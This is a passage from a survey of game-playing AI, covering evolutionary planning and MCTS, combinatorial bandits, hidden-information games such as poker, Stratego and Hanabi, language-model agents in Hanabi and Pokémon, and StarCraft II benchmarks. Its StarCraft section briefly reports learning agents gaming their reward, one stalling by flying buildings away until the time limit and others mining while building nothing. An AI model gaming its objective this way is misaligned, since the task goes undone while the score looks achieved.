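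Crossover and mutation can both produce illegal actions, which the program has to repair. If one parent's action is impossible during crossover, perhaps because the unit has already moved, the program uses the other parent's. If neither works, it tries the next action in the parents' sequences, and if that fails, it picks a random legal one. After a mutation, it replaces any later actions that have become illegal.

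When time runs out, OEP plays all five actions of the best turn, whereas the earlier method plays only the first and then plans again. Crossover and mutation can change the first action as easily as the last. OEP ignores the opponent's reply. Justesen and colleagues tried simulating replies to each turn and scoring it by the worst result found, but this made no significant difference. They suggest that a few simulated replies are unreliable when so many are possible.

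### Whole turns against single actions

In the main experiments, each pair of agents played 100 games, with each agent starting half of them. All agents had six seconds per turn on one processor, and a draw counted as half a win. The 2017 paper added two modified versions of MCTS. Bridge-burning MCTS divides its time into five phases and, after each phase, fixes one action and discards the alternatives. Non-exploring MCTS sets the exploration constant C to 0, and its simulations always follow a quick rule that favours damage and healing.

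| Agent | Greedy Action | Greedy Turn | Plain MCTS | Bridge-burning MCTS | Non-exploring MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 48.5% | 22% | – | 4.5% | 0% |
| OEP | 90% | 80.5% | 98% | 52% | 42% |
| Bridge-burning MCTS | 93% | 73.5% | 95.5% | – | 20% |
| Non-exploring MCTS | 98% | 77% | 100% | 80% | – |

Plain MCTS did no better than Greedy Action. OEP evaluated 9,344 different outcomes per turn, about 46 times as many as plain MCTS. The number of outcomes alone doesn't explain OEP's success, because Greedy Turn evaluated 579,912 and still lost four games in five to OEP. A probable reason is that Greedy Turn varies the last actions first, so most of the turns it examines start with the same actions.

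The 2016 paper, which tested only plain MCTS, found that evolution was far stronger than tree search. The 2017 results change that conclusion, because OEP scored only 42% against non-exploring MCTS, although a difference of this size is not statistically significant in 100 games. OEP's 98% against plain MCTS therefore reflects the weakness of the usual exploration rule more than a weakness of tree search in general. Bridge burning tests this more cleanly because it changed only one feature of plain MCTS. Non-exploring MCTS changed both the exploration constant and the simulations, so its results can't show which change mattered more.

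Justesen and colleagues varied the number of action points per turn in Hero Academy from 1 to 25, with two seconds per turn. With ten or more points, online evolutionary planning (OEP) won at least 55% of its games against every version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A 55% win rate in 100 games could easily be luck, but the advantage appeared at all four of these turn lengths. With 20 or more points, a player can win within a few turns, so the result depends heavily on who starts. Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, write that evolutionary planning can beat tree search by a large margin in strategy games. In Hero Academy, it does so against plain MCTS but not against the modified versions at the standard five points.

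OEP also played people, with the hidden cards and chance events restored. People won 41 of the 55 completed games. Self-described experts won all 16 of theirs, and beginners won 13 of 26. Players abandoned another 56 games, often when they were behind. In 30 of those, the formula showed a clear leader, and counting them as wins for the leader gives people 54 wins out of 85.

### Looking past the end of the turn

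Evolutionary MCTS searches a tree of genomes. According to Świechowski and colleagues, each node contains a complete sequence of actions, and each branch represents a mutation. The root is a turn chosen by Greedy Action. Each child replaces one of its parent's actions with another legal one, and a repair step corrects any later action that this makes impossible. The program scores each altered turn with the formula instead of running a simulation, and uses the MCTS selection rule to choose which turn to alter further. With five action points and 30 options for each, the root has about 150 children. To search deeper, the program makes the best mutation permanent and starts again from the altered turn, 40 times per search.

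This method still plans only one turn. In *Evolutionary MCTS with Flexible Search Horizon*, Baier and Cowling (2018) let the genome continue into later turns. The search can change any of the agent's actions, while a fast greedy program chooses the opponent's. To find the best planning length, they tried 16 lengths for each number of action points, with 400 games per setting and one second per turn. The table gives some of their results against the original version.

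| Actions per turn | Best planning length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 actions | 85% |
| 5 | 10 actions | 62% |
| 10 | 12 actions | 60% |
| 15 | 15 actions | 62% |

With two actions per turn, the best agent planned more than seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns. With five actions, it planned only its own turn and the opponent's reply, and with 15, only its own turn. The win rates are slightly inflated because each is the best result from 16 settings. But in a separate test with 1,000 games per pairing, the new method beat every other agent, including OEP and both modified versions of MCTS, at every turn length.

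The new version also had a faster greedy program for generating and repairing actions, so Baier and Cowling tested the two improvements separately. The faster program helped most when turns were long, and planning further ahead helped most when they were short. With short turns, the game therefore separates agents that anticipate several turns from those that don't, while with long turns it mainly tests how well an agent can assemble one turn in the time available.

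### Orders for many units at once

In real-time strategy games, a player can give orders to all idle units at once. The order of these commands does not matter, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each unit, so ten units with five options each have almost ten million joint actions. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Ontañón, 2017) measured the number of joint actions in microRTS, a small game in which workers gather resources and build bases and armies. The measurements come from 120 games between a search agent and three scripted opponents on eight maps.

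| Map | Median joint actions | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, one base each | 14.5 | 1,466 | 265,000 |
| 12×12, one base each | 30.5 | 1.23 million | 614 million |
| 12×12, four bases each | 15,330 | 1.08 × 10^17 | 8.07 × 10^19 |

On the largest map, the average number of options per decision is about seven trillion times the median. Orders take time to carry out, so at many moments only a few units are free, while at others a whole army needs orders. Across the four 12×12 maps, two-thirds of decisions had fewer than 1,000 options and 14% had more than a million. The average for the four-base map omits states whose options the program could not count within two hours.

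The usual MCTS selection rule fails here because it tries every option once before it repeats any. With more options than simulations, it chooses almost at random. Ontañón treats the choice as a combinatorial bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with several machines has to learn from experience which one pays best, and here each unit is a machine with its own set of options. The solution, called naive sampling, assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly the sum of the values of its individual orders. Each simulation works as follows:

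1. Decide at random whether to explore or to exploit.
2. When exploring, choose an order for each unit separately, usually the one with the best average so far and sometimes a random one. Combine these orders and add the combination to a list.
3. When exploiting, choose the combination on the list with the best average result.
4. Simulate the game from there, then update the average for the combination and for each order in it.

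Nine units with eight options each have 134 million joint actions but only 72 individual orders, so 1,000 simulations spent exploring would try each order 125 times on average. Naive sampling assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly the sum of the values of its individual orders. This is often wrong, since two soldiers may need to attack the same enemy to defeat it. But naive sampling uses the assumption only to suggest combinations, and makes the final choice by how well each complete combination performed.

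Ontañón compared sampling methods on three single decisions, with 10,368, about a million, and 9.28 × 10^22 options. After 10,000 simulations, naive sampling found the best joint action in all three, but its lead was statistically significant only in the two larger ones. Results were more mixed in full games, where six agents played 2,400 games at each of six budgets, from 500 to 5,000 simulations per game cycle. A simpler method, which mostly repeats the best joint action found so far and sometimes tries a random one, came first at the smallest budget, though not by a significant margin. Naive sampling did best at budgets of 1,000 and above, with a clear lead over the simpler method at 1,000 and 2,000.

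At budgets of 1,000 to 3,000, the best agent looked only at its next joint action. The version that built a full tree came first at 4,000 and 5,000, but not by significant margins. As with long turns in Hero Academy, an agent with little time did better by concentrating on its current decision.

### Hand-written action abstractions

Another way to deal with so many options is to remove most of them before the search begins. An action abstraction replaces the game's legal actions with a smaller set, usually one designed by a person. In *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021), Perez-Liebana, Guerrero-Romero and colleagues use one for Tribes, an open-source version of the mobile game The Battle of Polytopia. Players research technology, develop cities and command armies. Strong agents have about 54 options at each step, and a turn can be played in about 10^7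 ways early in the game and 10^23 late in it. With 54 options at every step, these figures would correspond to turns of about four and 13 actions. Players also decide when to end their turn, which the language models in Lucca's hexfolk tournament often did too early.

The abstraction for Tribes consists of 57 scripts. Some carry out an action that has only one form, such as capturing a city. Others use expert rules to choose among several possibilities, such as where to move a unit or which enemy to attack. MCTS searches over these scripts instead of actions. The agent has 2,000 forward-model calls per decision and looks 20 actions ahead, which allows only about 100 simulations, or about two for each of the 54 options. Adding the scripts raised the win rate significantly, but the gain comes from both better search and expert knowledge about good moves.

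Abstraction can greatly reduce the number of joint actions in StarCraft. Uriarte and Ontañón (2016), in *Combat Models for RTS Games*, counted up to 10^300 joint actions for all of a player's units. Their abstraction divides the map into regions and groups units of the same type in each region. A group can move to a neighbouring region, attack or wait. A player with a base that can't act, a group of tanks with three options and a group of vehicles with two has 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 joint actions. With this abstraction, the count for a full game peaked at about 10^10.

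The researchers tested four versions of this abstraction with the same MCTS agent, playing 100 games with each against the game's built-in opponent. They removed the fog that normally hides enemy units and paused the game during each search. The agent won 60% of its games when the abstraction used only regions as locations and included every building. It won 25% when the abstraction included only the main bases, because this left out other buildings the agent had to destroy to win. Adding the narrow passages between regions as extra locations reduced the win rate to 2%, whichever buildings were included. Most of the games the agent didn't win ended at the 20-minute limit, and the version that won 60% never lost. Testing only one version could have made MCTS look fairly strong or useless, depending on the version.

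Changing the simulator that predicts battle results had a smaller effect, with win rates between 60% and 75%. Uriarte and Ontañón also ran two controls to help separate the effects of search and abstraction. Choosing orders at random within the best version of the abstraction won 3% of games, so most of the agent's success came from the search. The bot's original hand-written rules won 98%, so the search had not yet matched the expert strategy it replaced.

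## Hidden information: poker, Hanabi and the problem of partners

Uriarte and Ontañón tested MCTS on StarCraft without the fog of war. A planning agent has to start its simulations from a complete state, and a player who sees only part of the map doesn't have one. Card games pose the same problem on a smaller scale, which makes it easier to work out exactly what a player knows.

### Information sets and beliefs

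In Texas hold'em, a form of poker, each player starts with two private cards and cannot see the other 50, so a single opponent could hold any of 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. If we ignore the order of the remaining deck, these possibilities form the player's information set, the set of all states that the player cannot tell apart. Once the dealer turns up three shared cards, 47 cards remain unseen and the number of possible pairs falls to 1,081.

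A belief gives each state in the information set a probability, and the opponent's actions change these probabilities. If the player holds no ace, six of the opponent's 1,225 possible pairs, or 0.5%, are two aces. Suppose the opponent always raises with two aces and raises with one in ten of their other hands. After a raise, two aces have a weight of 6 and all the other hands together have a weight of 1,219 × 0.1, or about 122, so the probability of two aces is now 6 ÷ 128, or 4.7%. If the opponent raised only with two aces, the player would be certain of the opponent's hand after a raise.

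The belief therefore depends on the opponent's strategy as well as on the cards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why this complicates the choice of a move. In chess, the right move leads to the most valuable position. In poker, the value of a raise with two aces depends partly on how often the player would have raised with weak cards, because an opponent who never expects a bluff will fold. A player therefore can't find the best action for one hand without also deciding how to play the others.

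### Why guessing the hidden cards fails

One simple way to plan is to guess the hidden cards, search as if the guess were correct, repeat this with other guesses and average the results. The MCTS player that Goadrich and colleagues tested on traditional card games worked this way. This method can go wrong, as a small example shows.

A card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. The player can take 0.5 points and stop, or bet on the colour, gaining 1 point if the guess is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Betting is worth 0 on average, so the player should take the 0.5 points.

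A program that guesses the card before searching reaches the opposite conclusion. Whichever colour it guesses, its search finds that it can bet, name that colour and gain 1 point. The average value of betting is therefore 1, so the program bets, and only then has to name a colour without knowing the card. Researchers call this error strategy fusion, because the search merges two plans when the player can't tell which one to follow without seeing the card. More guesses don't help, because each gives the same wrong value.

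The error also makes the program treat information as worthless. Suppose the player can give up 0.2 points to look at the card before betting. Looking first is now the best option, worth 0.8 points, but the program still bets at once because its calculation assumes it will know the card anyway. In a game like Hanabi, such a program would assign little value to giving a partner a hint.

### Exploitability

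Players of games like poker have to vary their play, since a predictable player gives away their cards. This makes win rate a poor guide to how good a strategy is. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does, on average, against an opponent who knows it and always makes the best reply than a player would do if both sides played perfectly.

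Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against someone who always plays scissors, this player wins 50% of the games and loses 25%, which looks like skill. Against someone who always plays paper, the player wins 25% and loses 50%, an average loss of 0.25 points per game. Perfect play would break even, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per game, regardless of past opponents. Choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing strategy.

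Low exploitability guarantees a result against the most damaging opponent, but it doesn't maximise winnings against weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays scissors. Measuring exploitability also requires finding the best reply to a strategy. In large games nobody can search for it completely, so researchers often have to rely on strong human players to look for weaknesses.

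### From poker to Stratego

Two-player poker was an early success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the program Libratus beat champion players in 2017, partly by making unusually large bets that were not then part of top-level play. Such programs account for every hand a player might hold. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, which has only 1,326 possible hands, but the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information.

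Stratego has far more hidden information. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy's flag. A piece's type is revealed only when it fights. According to Sokota and colleagues, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself, had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the Gravon games website. It described DeepNash's play as close to a Nash equilibrium and very hard to exploit. Sokota and colleagues argue that the website was a weak test of this. Most strong players had left by then, and only 25 people appear in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19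 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but their criticism of DeepMind's testing doesn't depend on how good that program is.

Their program, Ataraxos, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. They told him the program would not adapt to his play, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. This comes closer to a test of exploitability than a website ranking does, because a leading player had the time, the knowledge and a financial reason to look for weaknesses. The match still can't rule out a weakness he failed to find.

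Ataraxos guesses hidden pieces too, but it avoids strategy fusion. Before each move, it works as follows:

1. A neural network trained on the program's own games produces likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move and each arrangement, the program plays the game forward for up to 40 moves. Another network chooses the moves for both sides from what each side could observe, so the simulated players can't act on the guess.
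3. The program averages the results for each candidate move and shifts its original move probabilities towards the better ones. A penalty stops it from moving too far from those probabilities.
4. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

Searching in this way raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Searching without the penalty in step 3 lowered it from 2,095 to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

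Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. They ran Ataraxos against five older Stratego programs that serve as a public benchmark, and it won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each. These scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark is of little use for comparing programs this strong.

Researchers have since used long series against top players to test programs in other games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest human players of an online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

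### When hidden information tests memory

In many games, an agent can infer some of what it can't currently observe by remembering what it has seen. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) examine whether the usual benchmarks measure this ability. They object that researchers test most algorithms only on simple kinds of hidden information, such as random noise or missing numbers, and often don't explain why they chose particular tasks.

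One popular set of tasks hides either the positions or the speeds of a simulated robot's joints. In about half of them, an agent can work out the missing speeds from the last few positions. Tao and colleagues compared an agent that had a memory but incomplete observations with one that had full information but no memory. The agent with less information did better more often than not, so filling in the missing numbers can't have been the main difficulty. Changing the size of the neural network, or the number of copies of a task the agent trained on at once, also affected the results.

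They propose training otherwise similar agents with different amounts of information and comparing the scores. If the better-informed agent scores clearly higher, they call the task memory-improvable. In their version of Battleship, the player fires at squares on a grid and observes only whether the last shot hit. An agent with no memory sets the lower limit, and one that also sees a record of all earlier shots sets the upper limit. An agent that can see the ships would set the upper limit too high, because memory can't reveal a ship that hasn't been hit.

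Tao and colleagues built a collection of tasks that pass this test, including Battleship on a ten-by-ten grid, mazes and a survival game with the player's inventory cropped out of the picture. Three learning methods with memory, each trained 30 times per task, scored above the agent without memory and below the better-informed agent on every task. A method that improves on such a task is therefore probably making better use of past observations. Some of the tasks still hide parts of the observation artificially, like the tests that Tao and colleagues criticise, but the comparison shows that the hidden parts matter.

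The test covers only part of the problem of hidden information, because Tao and colleagues deliberately leave out opponents whose strategies the agent doesn't know. Even a poker player who remembers every card and bet has to work out what the opponent's bets mean.

### Hanabi

Hanabi raises the same difficulty among partners. Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players.

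On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which costs one of the group's eight information tokens. The player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token, and draw a new one.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour's stack, it stays on the table. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile, and the group loses one of its three lives.

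The group scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but under the official rules it scores 0 if it loses all three lives. Some shuffles make a perfect score impossible.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so a hint has to convey more than it literally states. If a player points out a single red card, the partner can usually infer that the card is playable, since there would be little other reason to mention it.

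Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo play in that order, the white stack has reached 1 and the red stack is empty. Ana tells Cleo that one of her cards is a 2. Cleo will probably assume it is the white 2 and try to play it. Ben can see that it is the red 2, and that playing it now would lose the team a life. Ana's hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, Cleo plays her red 2, and the team has played two cards using one hint token.

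Hanabi programs can use codes that human players would be unlikely to invent. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, numbers the eight possible instructions to a player (play or discard any one of four cards) from 0 to 7. To give a hint, it works out the best instruction for each of the other four players, adds the four numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by eight. The remainder determines which of the four players receives the hint and whether it is about colour or number. If the instructions are 3, 6, 1 and 5, the sum is 15 and the remainder is 7. The player whose instruction is 6 can see everyone else's cards, so they can work out the 3, 1 and 5 and then recover the 6. A single hint therefore gives all four partners their instructions, provided they all use the same code.

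### Playing with copies of oneself

Bard and colleagues set two challenges. In self-play, the researchers control all the players and look for the strategy that earns the team the highest score. In ad hoc play, the agent joins teammates it has never met, after seeing ten games those teammates played together.

In 2019, learning agents were fairly good at two-player Hanabi in self-play. Rainbow, which had done well on Atari, averaged 20.64 points after 100 million turns of training. An actor-critic agent, which learns both how to act and how good its situation is, averaged 22.73 after 20 billion. A program called BAD, which tracks what all players know in common, reached 23.92. With five players, Rainbow and the actor-critic agent fell to 15.26 and 16.80, while a hand-written program with a code similar to HatBot's scored 24.89.

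Scores have since moved close to the maximum of 25. A version of Ataraxos for Hanabi averages 24.65 with two players and gets a perfect score in 78% of games. With five players it averages 24.41, still below the hand-written program's score from 2019. Small gains near the maximum are hard to make, but self-play scores are now a poor guide to which of the leading agents is the better partner.

Bard and colleagues already found signs of this in 2019, when they paired agents that had trained separately with the same method, a test now known as cross-play. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but most pairs did much worse, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other agent. The agents had learned codes that worked only with partners that had learned them too. One used colour hints to mean that a partner could discard their fourth card, while another used them to show which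 card to play.

Another imaginary game shows why training with copies leads to this. Two players must each press one of five buttons without talking, and they score only if they press the same one. Four of the buttons earn 10 points, and the fifth, which is blue, earns 8. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the four valuable buttons and always score 10 with that copy. Two agents that trained separately will pick the same one only a quarter of the time, so they average 2.5 points. If both had chosen the blue button, they would have scored 8 every time.

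### Repairs for cross-play

Other-play is a training method that keeps agents from relying on arbitrary choices. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so the training program can swap them at random for one of the partners. A rule such as "a red hint means play your first card" then fails, and the agents have to find rules that don't depend on which colour is which. In the button game, shuffling the four identical buttons would lead both agents to choose blue.

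*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tested the method with people who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play, which had scored 23.99 with a copy of itself. Teams in this test kept their points after losing all three lives, so the results can't be compared with scores under the official rules.

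Other-play doesn't remove every private code. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, other-play agents averaged 23.98 with copies of themselves but 17.36 with separately trained agents. Off-belief learning instead controls how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At the lowest level, the agent assumes that its partner has been acting at random, so it takes hints literally. It then learns to play as well as it can under that assumption. At the next level, it assumes that its partner played like the agent from the level below, and so on. Because every training run starts from the same interpretation, separate runs develop similar conventions.

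Other-play requires someone to specify which parts of a game are interchangeable, and off-belief learning requires a simulator and a lot of extra computation.

Pairing agents from separate training runs of the same code may also be too easy a test, because other research teams would write their own versions of the method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained 22 variants of other-play on Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Pairs of agents averaged 4.89 points when they came from the same variant and 4.85 when they came from different ones. Differences in the code did not matter here, but the study covers one method in one game, and partners in real use may have learned in entirely different ways.

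### Human partners and language models

People are the most important of these partners, but experiments with them are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built bots to stand in for them. They first trained a network to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They then improved it by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. Other researchers can't download the bots. They have to register an experiment in advance, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the bots over the internet. These restrictions make it harder to tailor an agent to the bots.

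All the games came from players who follow a set of conventions called H-group. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix these conventions in different ways, so the bots don't all reflect a single strategy. Even so, the bots represent one community of experienced players, and a beginner might be a very different partner.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used the two-player bots to test language models. Each model had two hours to write and improve a program that plays Hanabi. It was told to write one that would work with independently written partners, but it could test its programs only with copies of themselves. The finished program then played without the model's help. In one condition, the model also received a description of the basic H-group conventions. The table shows average scores in two-player games, where losing all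 three lives counts as 0. Will-Hanabi is a bot that the game's community wrote to follow the H-group conventions.

| Agent | Copy of itself | Separately trained or written copy | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO (ordinary self-play) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
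| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high-entropy version of IPPO, which is strongly rewarded for varied play during training, almost eliminates the gap between the first two columns, but it does worse with the human-like bots than ordinary IPPO. An agent can therefore coordinate almost perfectly with others trained the same way and still be a bad partner for other agents. Chirra and colleagues treat good cross-play between training runs as necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers.

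The language models' programs score lower with copies of themselves, but their scores drop much less when the partner changes. The written conventions raised Fable 5.1's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. They did not help with the human-like bots. That score fell from 19.34 to 18.17, but with only six programs per condition, the difference could be chance.

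The hybrid agent is a neural network that learns by self-play and earns an extra reward for choosing the same moves as a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after being given the conventions. The hybrid matches the specialist agents in self-play and scores highest with both kinds of unfamiliar partner.

Part of this may come from text about Hanabi in the models' training data. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models about the H-group conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions and 42% to 75% on worked examples. So even without the description, the models probably knew something about how people play, while the specialist agents started with no such knowledge. This knowledge is useful for playing with people, but it makes the comparison a poor test of whether a model can work out a stranger's conventions for itself.

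### Pokémon battles

In Pokémon battles, agents face an opponent instead of a partner, and specialist agents compete directly with language models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition whose battling track used Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator in which two players fight with teams they have built in advance. Each turn, both players choose at the same time from about nine actions each, and chance affects the results. Much of the opposing team's make-up stays hidden until it affects the battle. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns.

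The organisers gave entrants data from 4 million human battles and 18 million battles between programs, along with trained agents to build on. They also provided a harness for language models that describes the battle in text and can search a few moves ahead. Agents played ranked battles against one another and the organisers' own agents. The main rating came from a model fitted to each agent's whole record of at least 250 battles, because Elo ratings fluctuated too much. The competition used two sets of rules, one from the first generation of Pokémon games and one from the ninth. The best eight teams under each set went on to a knockout, in which the first to win 50 battles advanced.

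Specialist programs took all 16 places. Thirteen places went to teams that had extended the organisers' reinforcement learning agents, and three went to independent learning or search programs. PA-Agent, which learned from human battles and then from battles between programs, won the first-generation final 50–28. FoulPlay, a search program, won the ninth-generation final 50–14.

FoulPlay starts with a list of the ways people usually equip each Pokémon and rules out possibilities as the battle goes on. For example, the damage an attack causes narrows down a Pokémon's strength, and using certain moves shows that it can't be holding some items. FoulPlay then picks likely versions of the opposing team and runs MCTS on them, which can lead to strategy fusion. It still won, possibly because each turn reveals more about the opposing team, so guessing does less harm than in a game where players can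 conceal their hands until the end.

The language models' results are harder to interpret. Some lost on time or switched to a simpler fallback method when time ran short, so the competition partly measured speed. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with nearly unlimited thinking time. They also observed that weaker models would "panic" after a small mistake and lose battles they could still have won. The models dated from 2025, and the Hanabi results suggest that newer ones could write a battling program in advance instead of choosing every move under time pressure.

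Specialist systems also led in the competition's other track, a race through the opening part of Pokémon Emerald. The winning team had a language model break the task into steps and write a script for each, then trained neural networks on those scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Its agent finished in 40 minutes, while the fastest system that relied on a language model throughout took 89 minutes.

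Karten and colleagues compared the battling scores of 16 models with their results on 49 standard language-model benchmarks, and conclude that battling measures something almost unrelated to what those benchmarks measure. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in the standard results but only 27% of the variation in battling. However, the rank correlation between battling and the most similar benchmark was 0.77, which is strong, though any such figure is uncertain with only 16 models. All the models also played through a harness, so a low battling score may partly reflect how well a model worked with that software.

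## Real-time pressure: StarCraft and games that do not wait

Some of the language models in the Pokémon competition lost battles because they ran out of time. Pokémon battles are turn-based, so the position at least stayed the same while the models were thinking. In a real-time game, the situation keeps changing, and a good move may be useless by the time it takes effect.

### The time budget

Real-time games advance in small steps called ticks. The number of steps that a planning agent can simulate before each decision is

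(time between decisions − delay) ÷ time to simulate one step

The delay is the time the agent needs to receive and process an observation and send its action. The GVGAI contests limited this delay to 40 ms.

StarCraft II is much slower to simulate than the GVGAI games. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds et al., 2017) reports that the game runs at 22.4 ticks per second on its "fast" setting, or about 45 ms per tick. One processor thread could simulate 200 to 700 ticks per second on a full-size map, or one tick every 1.4 to 5 ms. An agent that decided on every tick with no delay could therefore simulate 9 to 31 ticks per decision. With a delay of 110 ms, it would still be working on one decision when the next two were due. If it decided only on every eighth tick, it would have 357 ms per decision, or 247 ms after the delay, enough to simulate about 50 to 170 ticks.

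At best, this lets the agent simulate one possible future for less than eight seconds of play, or 17 possible futures for under half a second each. A ten-minute game lasts more than 13,000 ticks, and simulating it once would take 19 to 67 seconds. Using parallel processors or deciding less often increases the budget, but an agent that decides less often also reacts more slowly.

A learning agent avoids most of this computation, because it only has to run its neural network once per decision. Language models don't simulate either, but they may write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In a game that runs at 60 frames per second, a model that reasons for ten seconds responds to a situation that is 600 frames old, and its previous action stays in force until it answers.

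### StarCraft II as a research environment

In StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas to pay for more workers, buildings, research and soldiers. A player who spends heavily on workers can build a larger army later but is weaker in the meantime. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Games last from a few minutes to an hour, and a choice made in the first minutes may decide a battle much later.

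A player may control hundreds of units but sees only the parts of the map near them. The rest is hidden by the "fog of war", so players send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. The screen also shows only part of the map in detail, so players have to move a camera to look elsewhere.

The number of possible actions depends on how researchers describe them. The 2017 environment copies a person's mouse and keyboard, and Vinyals and colleagues put the number of choices at about 10^8. DeepMind's later agent, AlphaStar, could select any group of its units directly, which raised the number to about 10^26 at each step. This is roughly what one would expect, because a player with 60 units can select about 10^18 different groups of them. With 300 types of action and 65,536 target points on the map, that makes about 2 × 10^25 combinations.

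DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard Entertainment, released the 2017 environment together. Agents receive the screen and the overview map as simplified layers that show, for example, unit types or health. The reward can be either the result of the game or a running score that adds up a player's resources, research, units and buildings. Seven mini-games isolate parts of play, such as collecting minerals or winning a small battle. Other researchers later turned small battles into a separate benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.

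Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on each mini-game for 600 million steps, with 100 different settings for each. They also recorded scores for a novice, a game tester at DeepMind, and for a player in Grandmaster, the game's top league. The last column below rescales the best network's score the same way as the Atari scores, with the Grandmaster as the human reference.

| Mini-game | Random play | Novice | Grandmaster | Best network | Rescaled |
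|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| Find and defeat Zerglings | 4 | 46 | 61 | 49 | 79% |
| Collect mineral shards | 17 | 133 | 177 | 104 | 54% |
| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 | 53% |
| Defeat Roaches | 1 | 41 | 215 | 101 | 47% |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 23 | 729 | 727 | 96 | 10% |
| Build marines | under 1 | 138 | 133 | 6 | 4% |

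The networks came closest to the Grandmaster where the task was to move quickly to a target. They did worst at building marines, which requires a player to gather resources and construct two kinds of building before training any. Vinyals and colleagues considered this mini-game the closest to the full game. The human scores are rough, since the novice slightly outscored the Grandmaster on two mini-games.

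In the full game, the networks never learned to win a single game against the easiest of the ten built-in opponents. The most successful network trained on results alone avoided defeat by flying its buildings out of reach until the 30-minute limit. Networks trained on the running score mostly left their first workers mining and built nothing, because mining alone kept the score rising and attempts to build usually disrupted the mining.

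Learning agents soon got much better at the mini-games, and one in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) beat the Grandmaster's scores on four of the seven. This was weak evidence that agents could play the full game well, which requires a player to combine all the skills the mini-games test and choose among them for thousands of steps.

### AlphaStar's league

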